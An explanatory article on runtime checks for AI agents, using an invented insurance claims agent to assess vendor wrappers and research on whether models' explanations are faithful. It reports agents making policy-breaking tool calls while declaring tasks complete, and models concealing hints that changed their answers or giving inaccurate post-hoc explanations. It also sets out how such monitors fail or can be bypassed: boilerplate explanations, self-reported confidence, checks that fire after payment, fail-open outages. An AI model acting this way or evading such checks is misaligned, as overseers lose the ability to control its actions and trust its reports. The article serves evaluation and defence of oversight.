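# Runtime Checks on AI Agents' Decisions: Required Explanations, Alternatives, Confidence Scores and Audit Trails

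## What is a runtime check on an agent's decision?

A runtime check is a rule that software applies to an AI agent while the agent is working. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and using software tools, for example to read a database or make a payment. Each request to use a tool is a tool call. The rule sits in a wrapper, a layer of software around the agent that monitors its decisions or tool calls and can allow, flag or stop them. When a check fails, the wrapper usually either warns, which flags the run but lets it continue, or blocks, which stops the run.

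Many runtime checks apply to the tool call itself, such as a ceiling on payments. Others apply only to what the agent has written about its decision, such as requiring an explanation of a certain length or a confidence score above some minimum. Checks on the written account take little compute and are easy to show to an auditor, but they don't test whether the decision was good.

Ordinary business software has less need of such rules because it runs the same steps in the same order, so its owner can test them before release. An agent chooses its steps as it runs. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) call the resulting sequence an execution path and point out that the same agent may follow different paths on different runs of the same task. Its owner therefore has no single behaviour to verify in advance.

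### A claims agent

Suppose a home insurer has an agent that must pay each claim, deny it, or refer it to a human claims handler. Passing a decision to a human is called escalation. A customer reports that a pipe burst under the kitchen sink and asks for $4,200. The agent opens the claim file, reads the policy and the plumber's paperwork, and calls the payment tool with the claim number and the amount.

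It also writes a decision record, a structured entry describing this decision. The record lists the options (pay, deny, refer), names "pay" as the choice, and gives a confidence of 0.9. Its explanation reads, "The policy covers sudden escape of water, and the plumber's invoice supports the amount."

The example is invented, but insurers are moving towards it. *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process*, from iTnews, reports that the Australian insurer Suncorp planned to put about five agents into production, two of them to take in, classify and route new claims. In Suncorp's design for the whole process, agents also check coverage and calculate the settlement. *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*, from PYMNTS, reports that Allianz Partners has used agents to cut claims processing from days to minutes, while humans still make the decisions. The agent in the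 burst pipe example goes further because it pays the claim on its own.

*InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, gives some idea of how often such an agent would be right. It contains 3,780 claim files, which a language model generated from insurance rules. The six models tested made the correct pay-or-don't-pay decision in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Human claims experts, who judged about a tenth of the case families, made the correct decision in about 97% of cases. The models answered separate text requests rather than working through a claim as one continuous agent would, so these figures can't be applied directly to a live system.

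Besides the payout, each claim involves about 23 small judgments, such as whether the customer disclosed a fact truthfully. Accuracy on single judgments went as high as 95.48%, but the best model got all of them right in only 36.9% of claims. Most of that drop is expected, since 95.48% accuracy over 23 judgments would leave about 35% of claims free of error if errors fell at random. A model could also reach the correct payment despite a wrong judgment about, for instance, what caused the loss. A correct payment is therefore weak evidence that the agent's stated reasons are correct, and the agent can also give plausible reasons for a wrong payment.

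### The action and the account of it

A wrapper can therefore inspect the requested action, including which tool the agent has requested, on which claim and for how much. It can also inspect the agent's account of the decision, which consists of the explanation, options and confidence in the record.

Checks on actions have a fairly settled form. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define theirs as a function

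g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

which the wrapper evaluates before the tool runs. *Agentao* (2026), which describes another wrapper, has a third outcome between the two, a prompt for confirmation. For the claims agent, a check of this type could refuse any payment above the sum insured, whatever the agent had written about it. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, make that independence a design rule: their gate accepts facts only from real tool results and from what the user typed, never from the model's own claims.

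A check on the account takes different inputs. In the same notation it would be

f(explanation, options, confidence) → {pass, warn, block}

and neither the claim file nor the policy appears in it. If the agent mistyped the payment as $42,000, the result of f would not change.

People sometimes confuse the decision record with the reasoning trace, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The agent, or its developer's code, files the decision record for others to read. Manning's textbook chapter *Reasoning* distinguishes a model's private reasoning from decision records and from the trace of actions and evidence, and it warns against treating generated rationales as proof.

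### Four rules

The documentation for Waxell's *Reasoning Policy*, a commercial wrapper, includes four rules for decision records, all off by default. Three set minimums, which default to 50 characters of explanation, two alternatives and a confidence of 0.7. The fourth, the logging rule, produces a warning when a run ends with no decision on record. The table compares what each rule measures with the quality its users presumably want.

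| Rule | Feature it measures | Quality its users hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum explanation length | Number of characters in the explanation | The agent had a good reason, and the text reports it truthfully |
| Minimum number of alternatives | Number of items in the list of options | The agent weighed other courses before choosing |
| Confidence threshold | Size of a number between 0 and 1 | The decision is probably right |
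| Decision logging | Existence of an entry | Someone can later reconstruct the decision and answer for it |

The burst-pipe record passes every check. Its explanation is 88 characters long, it lists three options, its confidence is 0.9, and the entry exists. Suppose the plumber wrote on the second page of the report that the joint had been seeping for months, and the policy excludes gradual leaks. The agent should then have denied the claim, or at least referred it, but the record would be the same and would still pass.

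The rules can also reject a correct decision. If the pipe did burst overnight, the payment was correct, but an agent that explained it with "Covered; invoice matches." would fail because the explanation is only 25 characters long.

A check on form tests only countable features of the record. A check on substance tests whether the record is true or the decision is right, for example by comparing the explanation with the plumber's report, or by having a human handler decide the same claim without seeing the agent's answer. Checks on form have the advantage of being repeatable. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a rule should always return the same result for the same input, because otherwise nobody can verify the audit log afterwards. A character count meets that standard, since an auditor who repeats it will get 88 again, but it doesn't test whether the agent's account of the leak is true.

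Checking the form of a record, such as a countable feature, could still help in two ways. It could help sort decisions, if those with short explanations or low confidence scores are bad more often. The requirement could also improve decisions, if an agent chooses better when it has to write out alternatives. Both are empirical claims, and one can be true without the other. For example, a confidence score might separate good payments from bad ones very well without making any payment better.

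There is some reason for caution about confidence scores, because an agent can report one that no one has estimated. In the documentation of Agno, a toolkit for building agents, the confidence value for a reasoning step defaults to 0.8, so a developer who never changes that setting gets a score above 0.7 without any estimate being made. In its guidance, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes a related distinction between a confidence signal from a separate evaluator and one that the agent reports about itself.

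### Why organisations want such rules

The most obvious reason for an automatic check is speed. According to TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk*, corporate governance grew up around people who approve things, while an agent calls tools and triggers other systems in milliseconds. Kaptein and colleagues say that requiring human approval for every action doesn't solve this, because a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review. They also doubt that a reviewer with a lot of context to read and little time does much more than rubber-stamp the request. An automatic rule is meant to pick out the few decisions that deserve a person's attention. For the insurer, the rule is useful only if it flags claims like the one involving the seeping joint.

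Organisations also want rules outside the model because nothing forces the model to follow the instructions it is given. An insurer can write "never pay for gradual leaks" into the agent's prompt, the standing text the model reads before each task. This makes a wrong payment less likely, but if the agent calls the payment tool anyway, the payment goes through.

Experiments on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with a written company policy, show how often this happens. Reddy and colleagues ran an airline agent whose tools would execute any well-formed request, even if the policy forbade it. With a cheap model, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without an error message. A stronger model, gpt-5.2, still attempted forbidden changes, and their checks stopped at least one call in 43 of its 250 runs. Yu and colleagues tested a smaller open model on the same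 airline tasks and found that 66.3% of the calls that changed something broke the policy, or 36.8% if its customer-confirmation clause is read more leniently.

Newer models still benefit from an outside check. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 solved 74.6% of telecom support tasks in all three attempts on its own and 82.5% with a wrapper that sent doubtful steps back for revision. But the wrapper mainly guarded against the model giving up too early, so the gain is weak evidence that such checks prevent forbidden actions.

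These results are good evidence for enforcement outside the prompt but much weaker evidence for the four rules, because the checks compared proposed actions with policies, tool data and conversations, and none counted the characters in an explanation. Reddy and colleagues note that the agent's own report did not expose the violation either, and that an agent may confidently declare the task complete after breaking the rules. An airline agent that wrongly cancels a booking could presumably still write a 50-character explanation.

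An article from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit information systems, predicts that auditors will ask whether rules were enforced at the moment of decision and won't accept a policy document alone. It distinguishes evidence, which shows afterwards what happened, from intervention, which can stop it, and argues that most companies can log what their AI systems do but cannot interrupt them. PYMNTS reports that US state insurance regulators are piloting a tool in 12 states to assess how insurers use AI, including in claims. Legal record-keeping duties also encourage runtime checks. A wrapper that evaluates every decision can, with little extra work, store an audit trail, the time-ordered record of what the agent received, decided and did. This probably explains part of the appeal of rules that mainly produce a tidy record.

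Surveys from 2026 suggest that both agents and worries about them have spread, though from a modest base. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which collected 1,719 responses from 97 nations in May and June. In that survey, 12% of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 3% in manufacturing. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, in which over half said that their AI can act on its own and 87% saw a gap in approval and control.

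A survey by OneTrust supports the same conclusion, though the company sells governance software and so has an interest in the result. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) reports that 47% of respondents said their organisations encourage agents with defined controls in place, and another 40% said theirs encourage them while still developing the controls. Nearly half reported at least one incident in the past year in which an AI system took an action that nobody had approved.

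Confidence in automatic checks may be falling. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports on companies that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% of respondents said that they let agents make certain changes to live systems on automated evaluation alone, or were building towards it within a year. In August the figure was 56%. A change in who answered could account for some of this large one-month drop. These figures don't show how many firms require an explanation of a set length or a confidence score above a set value.

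## How does a wrapper enforce the rules, step by step?

Waxell calls its rules on explanations, alternatives, confidence and logging the "reasoning policy", and its documentation is detailed enough to follow a single claim through the policy. An index of the documentation from 24 August describes the policy in similar terms (Waxell, 2026).

The product's Python package runs inside the agent's program, records what the agent does and sends the records to a server called the control plane. The rules are on the server, so an administrator can change them without touching the agent's code. Changes take effect immediately, according to Waxell's *Policy & Governance*. Waxell's *Policy Categories & Templates* lists 49 categories of rules, including the reasoning policy and others that limit spending, network access or the tools an agent may use.

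### The settings

Once an administrator turns the rules on, the default minimums are 50 characters, two options and a confidence of 0.7. A failed check only adds a warning to the run's log.

To stop the agent, the administrator has to change the response from "warn" to "block". One setting covers all three checks, so an insurer can't block claims that have no explanation while only warning about low confidence.

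The policy also sets a maximum "reasoning depth", 10 by default, which limits how far down agents can hand work to other agents. It doesn't limit how long an agent may think. A developer can also log the agent's intermediate reasoning, but these entries don't trigger any checks.

Waxell supplies some ready-made combinations of rules. "Minimal Explainability" requires 30 characters of explanation and only warns. "Monitoring Mode", for the first stage of a rollout, also only warns, but it requires 20 characters, two options and a confidence of 0.6. "Full Decision Audit", for regulated decisions, requires 50 characters, two options and a confidence of 0.75, turns on the logging rule, and blocks instead of only warning. The documentation gives no reason for choosing 50 characters over 30 or 20.

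### From decision to verdict

For the home insurer's claims agent, the documented sequence would run like this:

1. The program opens a run under the agent's name, and the server loads the reasoning rules that apply to that agent.
2. The agent reads the claim and chooses. The program passes the decision to a function named record_decision, with a label, the list of options, the chosen option, an explanation and a confidence score.
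3. The package holds the record until the next event that it tracks automatically, such as a call to the language model, or until the run ends.
4. The server compares the depth counter with its maximum. For each decision it then checks the length of the explanation, the number of options and the confidence score, in that order.
5. The server returns its verdict. "Allow" and "warn" let the program continue, while "block" raises an error inside it.
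6. When the run ends, the server looks for bias flags and, if the logging rule is on, for at least one recorded decision.

The developer can attach code that asks a human whether to override a block. If the human approves, the program continues as normal. If the human refuses or doesn't answer in time, the error stands. For the insurer, this could be a sensible way to escalate a doubtful claim. But Waxell also supplies a handler for tests that approves everything, and a developer who left it in place would cancel every block.

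When several policies apply, the server checks them in order of priority, collecting any warnings and stopping at the first block. So if a run breaks a spending limit, the server may never evaluate its explanation.

### Two claims under "Full Decision Audit"

Suppose a customer claims for damage that happened on 9 May under a policy that lapsed on 3 May. The agent correctly denies the claim. Its record contains three options (pay, deny, refer), a confidence of 0.95 and the explanation "Policy lapsed 3 May; loss dated 9 May."

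On another day the agent pays for the kitchen leak, even though the joint had been seeping for months and the policy excludes such leaks. This record lists two options, "pay the claim" and "approve the claim for payment", and gives a confidence of 0.9. The explanation is "The claim was reviewed carefully and the best option was selected."

| Check | Lapsed policy (correct denial) | Seeping joint (wrong payment) |
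|---|---|---|
| Explanation of at least 50 characters | 38, fails | 66, passes |
| At least two options | 3, passes | 2, passes |
| Confidence of at least 0.75 | 0.95, passes | 0.9, passes |
| At least one decision on record | Passes | Passes |
| Verdict | Block | Allow |

In the documented format, the error for the lapsed policy would read "Decision explanation too short (38/50 chars)". But the rejected explanation contains the two dates that settle the claim, and a claims handler could verify both in a minute. The 66-character explanation that passes would fit any claim, because it doesn't mention the leak, the policy or the invoice.

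Adding "Claim denied." to the lapsed-policy explanation would bring it to 52 characters, enough to pass, even though the record already lists denial as the choice. The original explanation would also pass under the "Minimal Explainability" or "Monitoring Mode" template. So whether a correct decision passes depends on which template the administrator picked.

The default minimum of 50 characters would also reject three of the four sample explanations in the vendor's own documentation, Waxell's *Behavior Tracking*, which are 23, 24, 32 and 50 characters long. These samples concern simple choices, such as how detailed an answer should be, for which a short explanation is reasonable. The reasoning policy's table of examples lists "Query is factual, high confidence" as 35 characters when it has 33, but both figures are below the minimum.

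### The application fills in every field

The server checks what the application sends and doesn't compare it with the claim file. A developer could write one fixed sentence and a fixed confidence of 0.9 into the program, and every claim would pass. The first code sample in Waxell's documentation uses fixed values for both, though only as an illustration. Another sample, for a hiring agent, takes them from the result of the evaluation. The server receives text and a number in both cases, so it can't distinguish fixed values from ones that come from an evaluation.

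Waxell (2026) also documents a limit on the total value of an agent's transactions. Like the reasoning policy, this limit depends on what the application reports. The total is the sum of the reported amounts, so a forgotten report would make it too low.

#### Alternatives

The alternatives check counts all the options listed, including the chosen one, so a minimum of two requires only one rejected option. The documented test checks only the length of the list, so entering "pay" twice would presumably satisfy it. An agent that weighed three options can still fail if the program submits only the chosen one, because the count is then one.

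Operad, another tool for recording agents' decisions, keeps the chosen action out of the list of alternatives and has a field for why the agent rejected each one. In its sample record, the agent approves a water-damage claim and gives separate reasons for not denying it and for not referring it to a human. A reviewer could check those reasons against the claim file, which is a clear improvement on a bare list of alternatives, but the application still supplies the reasons.

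#### Confidence

Waxell says the confidence rule requires a score on every decision. But it notes on the same page that the server skips the check when the score is missing, so only a score below the minimum counts as a violation. "Full Decision Audit" would have blocked the seeping-joint record if it had reported a confidence of 0.6, but would have let it through with the field left empty.

The field also stays empty if the developer does nothing. In Waxell's *Advanced*, the reference for the part of the package that controls a run, the confidence score defaults to no value and the explanation to empty text. The package also offers a shortcut that records whatever a decision function returns. If the function returns only the word "pay", the record has a choice but no explanation or score, so it would fail the explanation check but not the confidence check.

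A separate setting in Waxell's *Quality Policy* also looks like a confidence threshold, but its description includes the words "Informational only -- not enforced". Even an enforced threshold is useful only if the confidence scores are accurate, which has to be tested.

#### Logging

The logging rule only warns, even when the policy is set to block. "Full Decision Audit" would therefore stop the agent that explained its denial in 38 characters, while an agent that recorded no decision would finish with a warning. Waxell says the rule is meant to catch places where a developer forgot to add recording. A warning is adequate for that, but it is a weak safeguard against an agent that acts without explanation.

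When a language model requests a tool call, the package automatically records the choice of tool as a decision. The example in Waxell's documentation shows a label for such an entry but no explanation. If these entries count as decisions, a run could satisfy the logging rule with only unexplained tool calls. Alternatively, the entries might fail the explanation check because they have no text, so an insurer should find out which happens before turning on blocking.

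#### Bias

An administrator can turn on "bias detection" and list attributes such as gender, race and age. The server then checks whether the application raised any bias flags during the run. In the documented example, the developer's code has to detect the bias and raise the flag. An insurer that listed the attributes but wrote no such code would get no bias warnings, even if the agent was biased.

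Waxell's *Bias Trend Policy* instead says that the reasoning policy itself supplies the flags. The reasoning policy's documentation is more detailed on this point and includes working code, so it is probably the better guide. It also states that the bias check runs only after the agent has finished, so even a setting of "block" can't stop a biased decision midway.

#### Agents that work for other agents

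The claims agent might hand part of its work, such as reading the plumber's report, to a second agent. Waxell matches policies to agents by name, so a policy limited to the claims agent wouldn't cover the second one. The administrator has to apply the policy to all helpers of that type, or to every agent. Otherwise the rules might not cover the decision that matters most for the payment, which is whether the leak was sudden.

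### What may already have happened

A check can prevent a payment only if it runs before the payment is made. Because the package holds each record until a later event, the claims agent could record its decision and call the payment tool before the server has evaluated anything.

The documentation is inconsistent about when the evaluation happens. The reasoning policy's documentation places it at the next model call, tool call or recorded step, or at the end of the run if none of these follows. According to Waxell's overview of its policies, checks during a run happen at each recorded step if the developer has switched them on. The reference in *Advanced* lists these checks as on by default, but it also describes decisions as data that the package sends when the run ends. In the August documentation of a different policy, Waxell warns that agents using this package may not trigger checks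 between steps at all.

The server has a phase for checking tool calls, such as the payment, just before they run, but the reasoning policy belongs to two other phases, one during the run and one after it. According to Waxell's description, the package can also capture web requests and database queries automatically, so the payment request could itself be the next tracked event. Tracking the request wouldn't necessarily hold it back until a check had finished, though. The package's ordinary record of a tool call includes the result and the time taken, which exist only once the call is over.

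Waxell claims in its marketing that it enforces rules "before the next step executes, not after the damage is done". The documentation supports this for some rules. Under the policy on running code, the package reports the code to the server before running it, and the code never runs if the server blocks it. The log has separate entries for the check and the execution, so an auditor can see that blocked code has only the first. The documentation of the reasoning policy contains no similar assurance that a bad record stops the action it describes.

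A developer can narrow the gap by calling Waxell's flush command before the payment, which forces the package to send its records and prompts an evaluation. The protection then depends on the order of lines in the developer's program. An insurer could test it with an empty explanation and a dummy payment. If the payment goes through before the error appears, the check is reporting bad records without preventing anything.

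### When the server cannot be reached

A wrapper that relies on a separate server needs a rule for outages. If the server is unreachable, a fail-open wrapper lets the agent proceed without the check, while a fail-closed wrapper stops it. Waxell's package is fail-open by default: "If Waxell can't be reached, your agent keeps running" (Waxell, *Observe*).

During a run, the package tries each policy check only once, with a default time limit of two seconds. After two failed connections in a row, it stops trying for 30 seconds, then sends one request to test whether the server is back. Under the default setting, any claims the agent handles in that time would go ahead unchecked. The run's log records that the check didn't happen, so the insurer could find those claims afterwards.

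A single switch makes the package fail-closed, so that during an outage it blocks new runs, model calls, tool calls, network requests, code execution, changes to the agent's memory and the launch of further agents. Decision records aren't on the list, but blocking tool calls would stop the claims agent's payment, whatever its record contained.

Waxell describes both settings as defensible but neither as safe for everyone. For the insurer, fail-open risks wrong payments, while fail-closed makes customers with valid claims wait. Fail-open also lets anyone who can cut the connection bypass the rules. The same switch covers the reasoning policy and the rules on spending and tools. The choice should rest mainly on the spending and tool rules, because losing a spending limit for half a minute matters much more than losing a character count.

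### Boss: thresholds tied to actions

Loop Engine's *Decision Governance* describes Boss, which sits between an agent's reasoning and the system that carries out the work. Boss treats work as a series of transitions, such as moving a fraud alert from "open" to "dismissed". Each transition has its own guards and goes ahead only if they allow it. As described, this design avoids Waxell's uncertainty about timing, because the check doesn't wait in a buffer and must pass before the action can happen.

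According to Loop Engine, Boss first checks whether the agent has permission for the transition, then whether the record contains the required evidence, then whether the confidence score is high enough, and finally whether all the "hard" guards pass. A hard guard blocks the transition if it fails, while a "soft" guard gives a warning and lets the work continue. The administrator can make each guard hard or soft, whereas Waxell has a single setting for all three of its checks. A guard can also reserve a transition for humans, which blocks the agent however high its confidence score is.

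Boss also uses confidence differently. Its fraud-review example has two thresholds, 0.60 for escalating an alert to a human and 0.80 for dismissing it automatically. The most natural reading is that an agent with a score of 0.85 could dismiss the alert, while one with 0.70 could only escalate it. The example doesn't specify what happens below 0.60. Setting the required confidence by the consequences of the action makes more sense than using one minimum for every decision, because wrongly dismissing a fraud does more harm than an unnecessary review. However, the agent still supplies the score itself.

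The evidence guard requires particular fields. In an example about changes to computer infrastructure, the agent must supply a score for how much damage the change could do, a list of affected services and a plan for reversing it. If any of these is missing, Boss blocks the change. For the home insurer, the required fields might be the date the policy ended, the date of the loss and the cause of the damage. The lapsed-policy record already contains both dates, so it would need little more. The record for the seeping joint would fail until the agent filled in all three fields.

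This guard tests only whether each field is present, so Loop Engine's claim that it prevents agents from submitting incomplete reasoning goes too far. An agent that overlooked the second page of the plumber's report would enter "sudden escape of water" as the cause and pass. The guard is still a better check on form than a character count, because a separate program can compare a date in its own field with the insurer's database much more easily than a date somewhere in a paragraph.

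### Adjudon: a score from outside the model

Adjudon replaces the agent's stated confidence with a score of its own. According to Adjudon's *Governance infrastructure for autonomous AI*, the company's software combines three signals: base probability, decision entropy and similarity to past decisions. Base probability is presumably the probability that the model assigned to its output. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the options:

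H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each option. If a model gives "pay" 90% and "deny" and "refer" 5% each, the entropy is about 0.57 bits. If all three are equally likely it is about 1.58 bits, the maximum for three options. Low entropy means that the model strongly favours one answer, which may still be the wrong one.

Adjudon calls the result an external, calibrated assessment of how far to trust an output. Its description gives no formula for combining the signals and doesn't compare the scores with actual results, so "calibrated" remains the vendor's claim. Computing the score outside the model does prevent an agent from raising it by writing 0.9 in its record. But the similarity signal could work against the insurer. If the agent has paid hundreds of claims for leaks under kitchen sinks, another such payment will look familiar, and paying for the seeping joint might get a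 high score for that reason.

The insurer can then write rules that use the score. In Adjudon's *Policy Engine*, a rule can block a decision, send it to a queue for human review, approve it or raise an alert. A reviewer can approve, reject or escalate a queued decision, according to Adjudon's *Policies & Human Review*. The company also advertises a tamper-evident log of every decision, which protects the record of a decision but not its quality.

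Rules can refer to the agent's input and output as well as the score, and they can search for particular words. The insurer could send a payment to review whenever the plumber's report contains "seeping" or "months". This rule would have caught the bad payment without using the explanation or any confidence score, as long as the application sent the full report to Adjudon. It would miss a report that described the same leak in other words.

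Adjudon blocks or flags a decision by replying to the application with a status code, 403 for a block and 202 for a review. It claims to do this before the application can act on the decision, but the application has to send the decision first, wait for the reply and obey it. If the developer's program makes the payment and then reports it, a 403 will arrive too late, as a late block from Waxell would.

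## What does a minimum explanation length verify?

A minimum explanation length verifies that the explanation field holds at least a set number of characters. Waxell's minimum is 50 characters, or eight or nine English words. The check catches some faults, such as a field the developer never filled in or model output that broke off after a few letters. But it can also reject a useful explanation, like the 38-character denial, and accept an uninformative one, like the 66-character boilerplate.

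How far should a pass raise the insurer's trust in a decision? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds(right | pass) = odds(right) × P(pass | right) ÷ P(pass | wrong)

Suppose the claims agent is right on 80 claims out of 100 and writes at least 50 characters for 98% of its right decisions and 98% of its wrong ones. The last fraction is then 1, and 80% of the decisions that pass are right, the same as before the check. A pass is evidence that a decision is right only if wrong decisions come with short explanations more often than right ones do. That seems unlikely, because a language model can write a fluent sentence to support almost any decision.

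An organisation that sets a minimum explanation length may want a record of the agent's real reason, or may hope that writing an explanation will improve the agent's choice. Researchers have tested versions of both ideas, but nearly always on text much longer than 50 characters.

### Before or after the choice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. The position of an explanation therefore matters a great deal. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the usual order for a model that reasons before answering as

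c ~ M(· | x), then y ~ M(· | x, c)

where M is the model, x is the input, c is the reasoning trace and y is the answer. For the insurer, x would be the claim file and y the choice to pay, deny or refer. Because the model writes c first, c can change y. If the agent chooses first and explains afterwards, the order is

y ~ M(· | x), then e ~ M(· | x, y)

and the explanation e cannot have influenced the choice. The model is writing a justification for a decision that is already in front of it.

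An agent can also reason in a trace, choose, and then write a short explanation for the decision record. It can base that explanation on the trace, but nothing requires it to.

Waxell's decision record puts the explanation after the choice, so a model that fills in the fields in order explains a choice it has already made. A developer could have the model write the explanation first, but the length check would return the same result either way.

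*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a case in which a model's after-the-fact explanation was inaccurate. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced the computation inside the model. It combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, and left out the lookup. The answer was correct, and the explanation was plausible and long enough to pass a minimum length check.

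### What a faithful explanation would need

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the decision. Barez and colleagues break it down into four conditions, which apply to the burst-pipe record as follows:

- Causal relevance: each stated reason has to matter. If the agent would still have paid after reading that the invoice did not support the amount, then "the plumber's invoice supports the amount" fails.
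- Causal dependence: the decision has to come from the stated reasoning and not from some other cause.
- Completeness: the explanation has to include every critical factor, though not every internal computation.
- Soundness: the reasoning has to meet the standards of the field, which for an insurer include the wording of the policy.

Barez and colleagues are a little inconsistent about soundness. They say it isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but they then describe all four conditions as jointly necessary. It makes more sense to keep soundness separate, since an accurate account of a bad decision is useful. A faithful explanation for the seeping joint might read, "The first page describes a burst pipe. I did not use the second page." The payment would still be wrong, but a claims handler would know at once what had gone wrong.

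Length isn't part of any of the four conditions. A longer explanation can be more complete, which is probably the best argument for a minimum, but it can also contain more irrelevant reasons.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't observe directly what caused a model's answer. They can plant a cause of their own, though, and see whether the model mentions it. The standard test has four steps:

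1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, for instance by claiming that a professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, because there the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the model's text acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of those switches in which the model acknowledges the hint.

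A claims agent could find a hint that nobody planted, such as a stray note in the file saying that the agent approved the claim in an earlier session. If the note persuades the agent to pay, and the agent's explanation cites only the policy and the invoice, the insurer's record looks complete but omits the deciding factor.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team reordered the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked whichever option was in that position, and accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the ordering and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

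Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The traces that left out the hint were also longer than those that disclosed it, so greater length was not a sign of openness in this study.

Two models give only weak support for a general conclusion, so Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with published weights, from nine model families. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Across 41,832 runs, the models switched to the answer given by a text hint 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace openly relied on the hint.

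The traces did so in 69.7% of the switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict its rate. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Models disclosed 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to an answer key, 53.9% of those from a professor, and 35.5% of those that told the model it had chosen this answer before. The last kind is the closest to the stray note in the claim file.

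DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly double the earlier result. Young suggests that the new hints were blunter, that the model may have changed since, and that the judges used different criteria. So the percentages depend heavily on the set-up. But in both experiments, models often left out the hint that changed their answer.

### Longer traces were not more open

*Lie to Me* also includes the lengths of the traces, which makes it the most direct evidence on a length rule. These are the three models with the shortest traces and the three with the longest:

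| Model | Median trace length (tokens) | Switches in which the trace acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 827 | 73.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 951 | 84.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 993 | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,888 | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 3,290 | 81.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 3,818 | 56.9% |

The three terse models average 66% and the three wordy ones 69%, although the wordy models write more than three times as much. Young likewise found no consistent relationship across the whole set.

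The comparison is between models, so a given model could still be more open when it writes more. It also concerns thousands of tokens, not dozens of characters. But if length indicated honesty, we would expect at least some sign of it in this table.

The problem persists in newer models. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* measures how often a model follows a simple hint without disclosing it, then subtracts how often it picks the same option without the hint. The difference was positive for every model tested, ranging from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 points for GPT-5.5.

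### What reaches the reader

The rates in *Lie to Me* are for reasoning traces. A decision record is closer to the text that a model writes for its user, and that text reveals much less than the traces do.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) went back to the same 12 models and searched the trace and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. The search covered 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer. Both mentioned the hint in 32.4% of cases, only the trace did in 55.4%, only the answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. A reviewer who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases.

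The hint appeared in 93.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces but in none of its 819 answers, so the model is less open than the table above suggests. Qwen3.5-27B was much more consistent, and the hint appeared in the trace but not the answer in 19.6% of cases.

The gap is probably smaller than these figures imply. The search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", and a trace of several thousand tokens may well contain one of them by chance. The prompt also told the models to select one answer and didn't ask for their reasons, so a model that leaves the professor out of a short answer isn't necessarily hiding anything. An agent might disclose more in a decision record, which does require a reason.

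Even so, the direction of the gap is clear enough to guide a choice. An insurer that wants to record the real reason for a decision would gain more from storing the trace, if the model's provider exposes it, than from raising the minimum explanation length from 50 characters to 100.

### How reliable are the faithfulness scores?

Judging whether a trace "acknowledges" a hint is difficult. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases classified 74.4% as faithful. The same search, with a panel of three language models for the unclear cases, classified 82.6% as faithful. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% as faithful, which is the figure used in *Lie to Me*.

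The disagreement was greatest for hints from a professor, where the panel method found 97.3% faithful and Sonnet 53.9%. Cohen's κ, a standard measure of agreement between two judges, puts this in perspective:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the judges agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance, given how many cases each one calls faithful. For the professor hints, the two methods agreed on 56.5% of cases and would have agreed on about 53.7% by chance. That makes κ about 0.06, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

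Most of the dispute is over what counts as disclosure. Suppose a trace begins by noting the professor's opinion, then works through some chemistry and arrives at the professor's answer. A search for phrases would count this as disclosure. A stricter judge would count it only if the trace presents the opinion as a reason for the answer, and might decide that the chemistry didn't actually lead to the answer. In 883 cases the panel method labeled the trace faithful and Sonnet labeled it unfaithful, while the reverse happened in only 2.

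The choice of classifier can change a model's rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first out of 12 with the panel method and seventh with Sonnet. If a vendor advertised its agent's explanations as "95% faithful" without naming the classifier, the insurer would learn very little.

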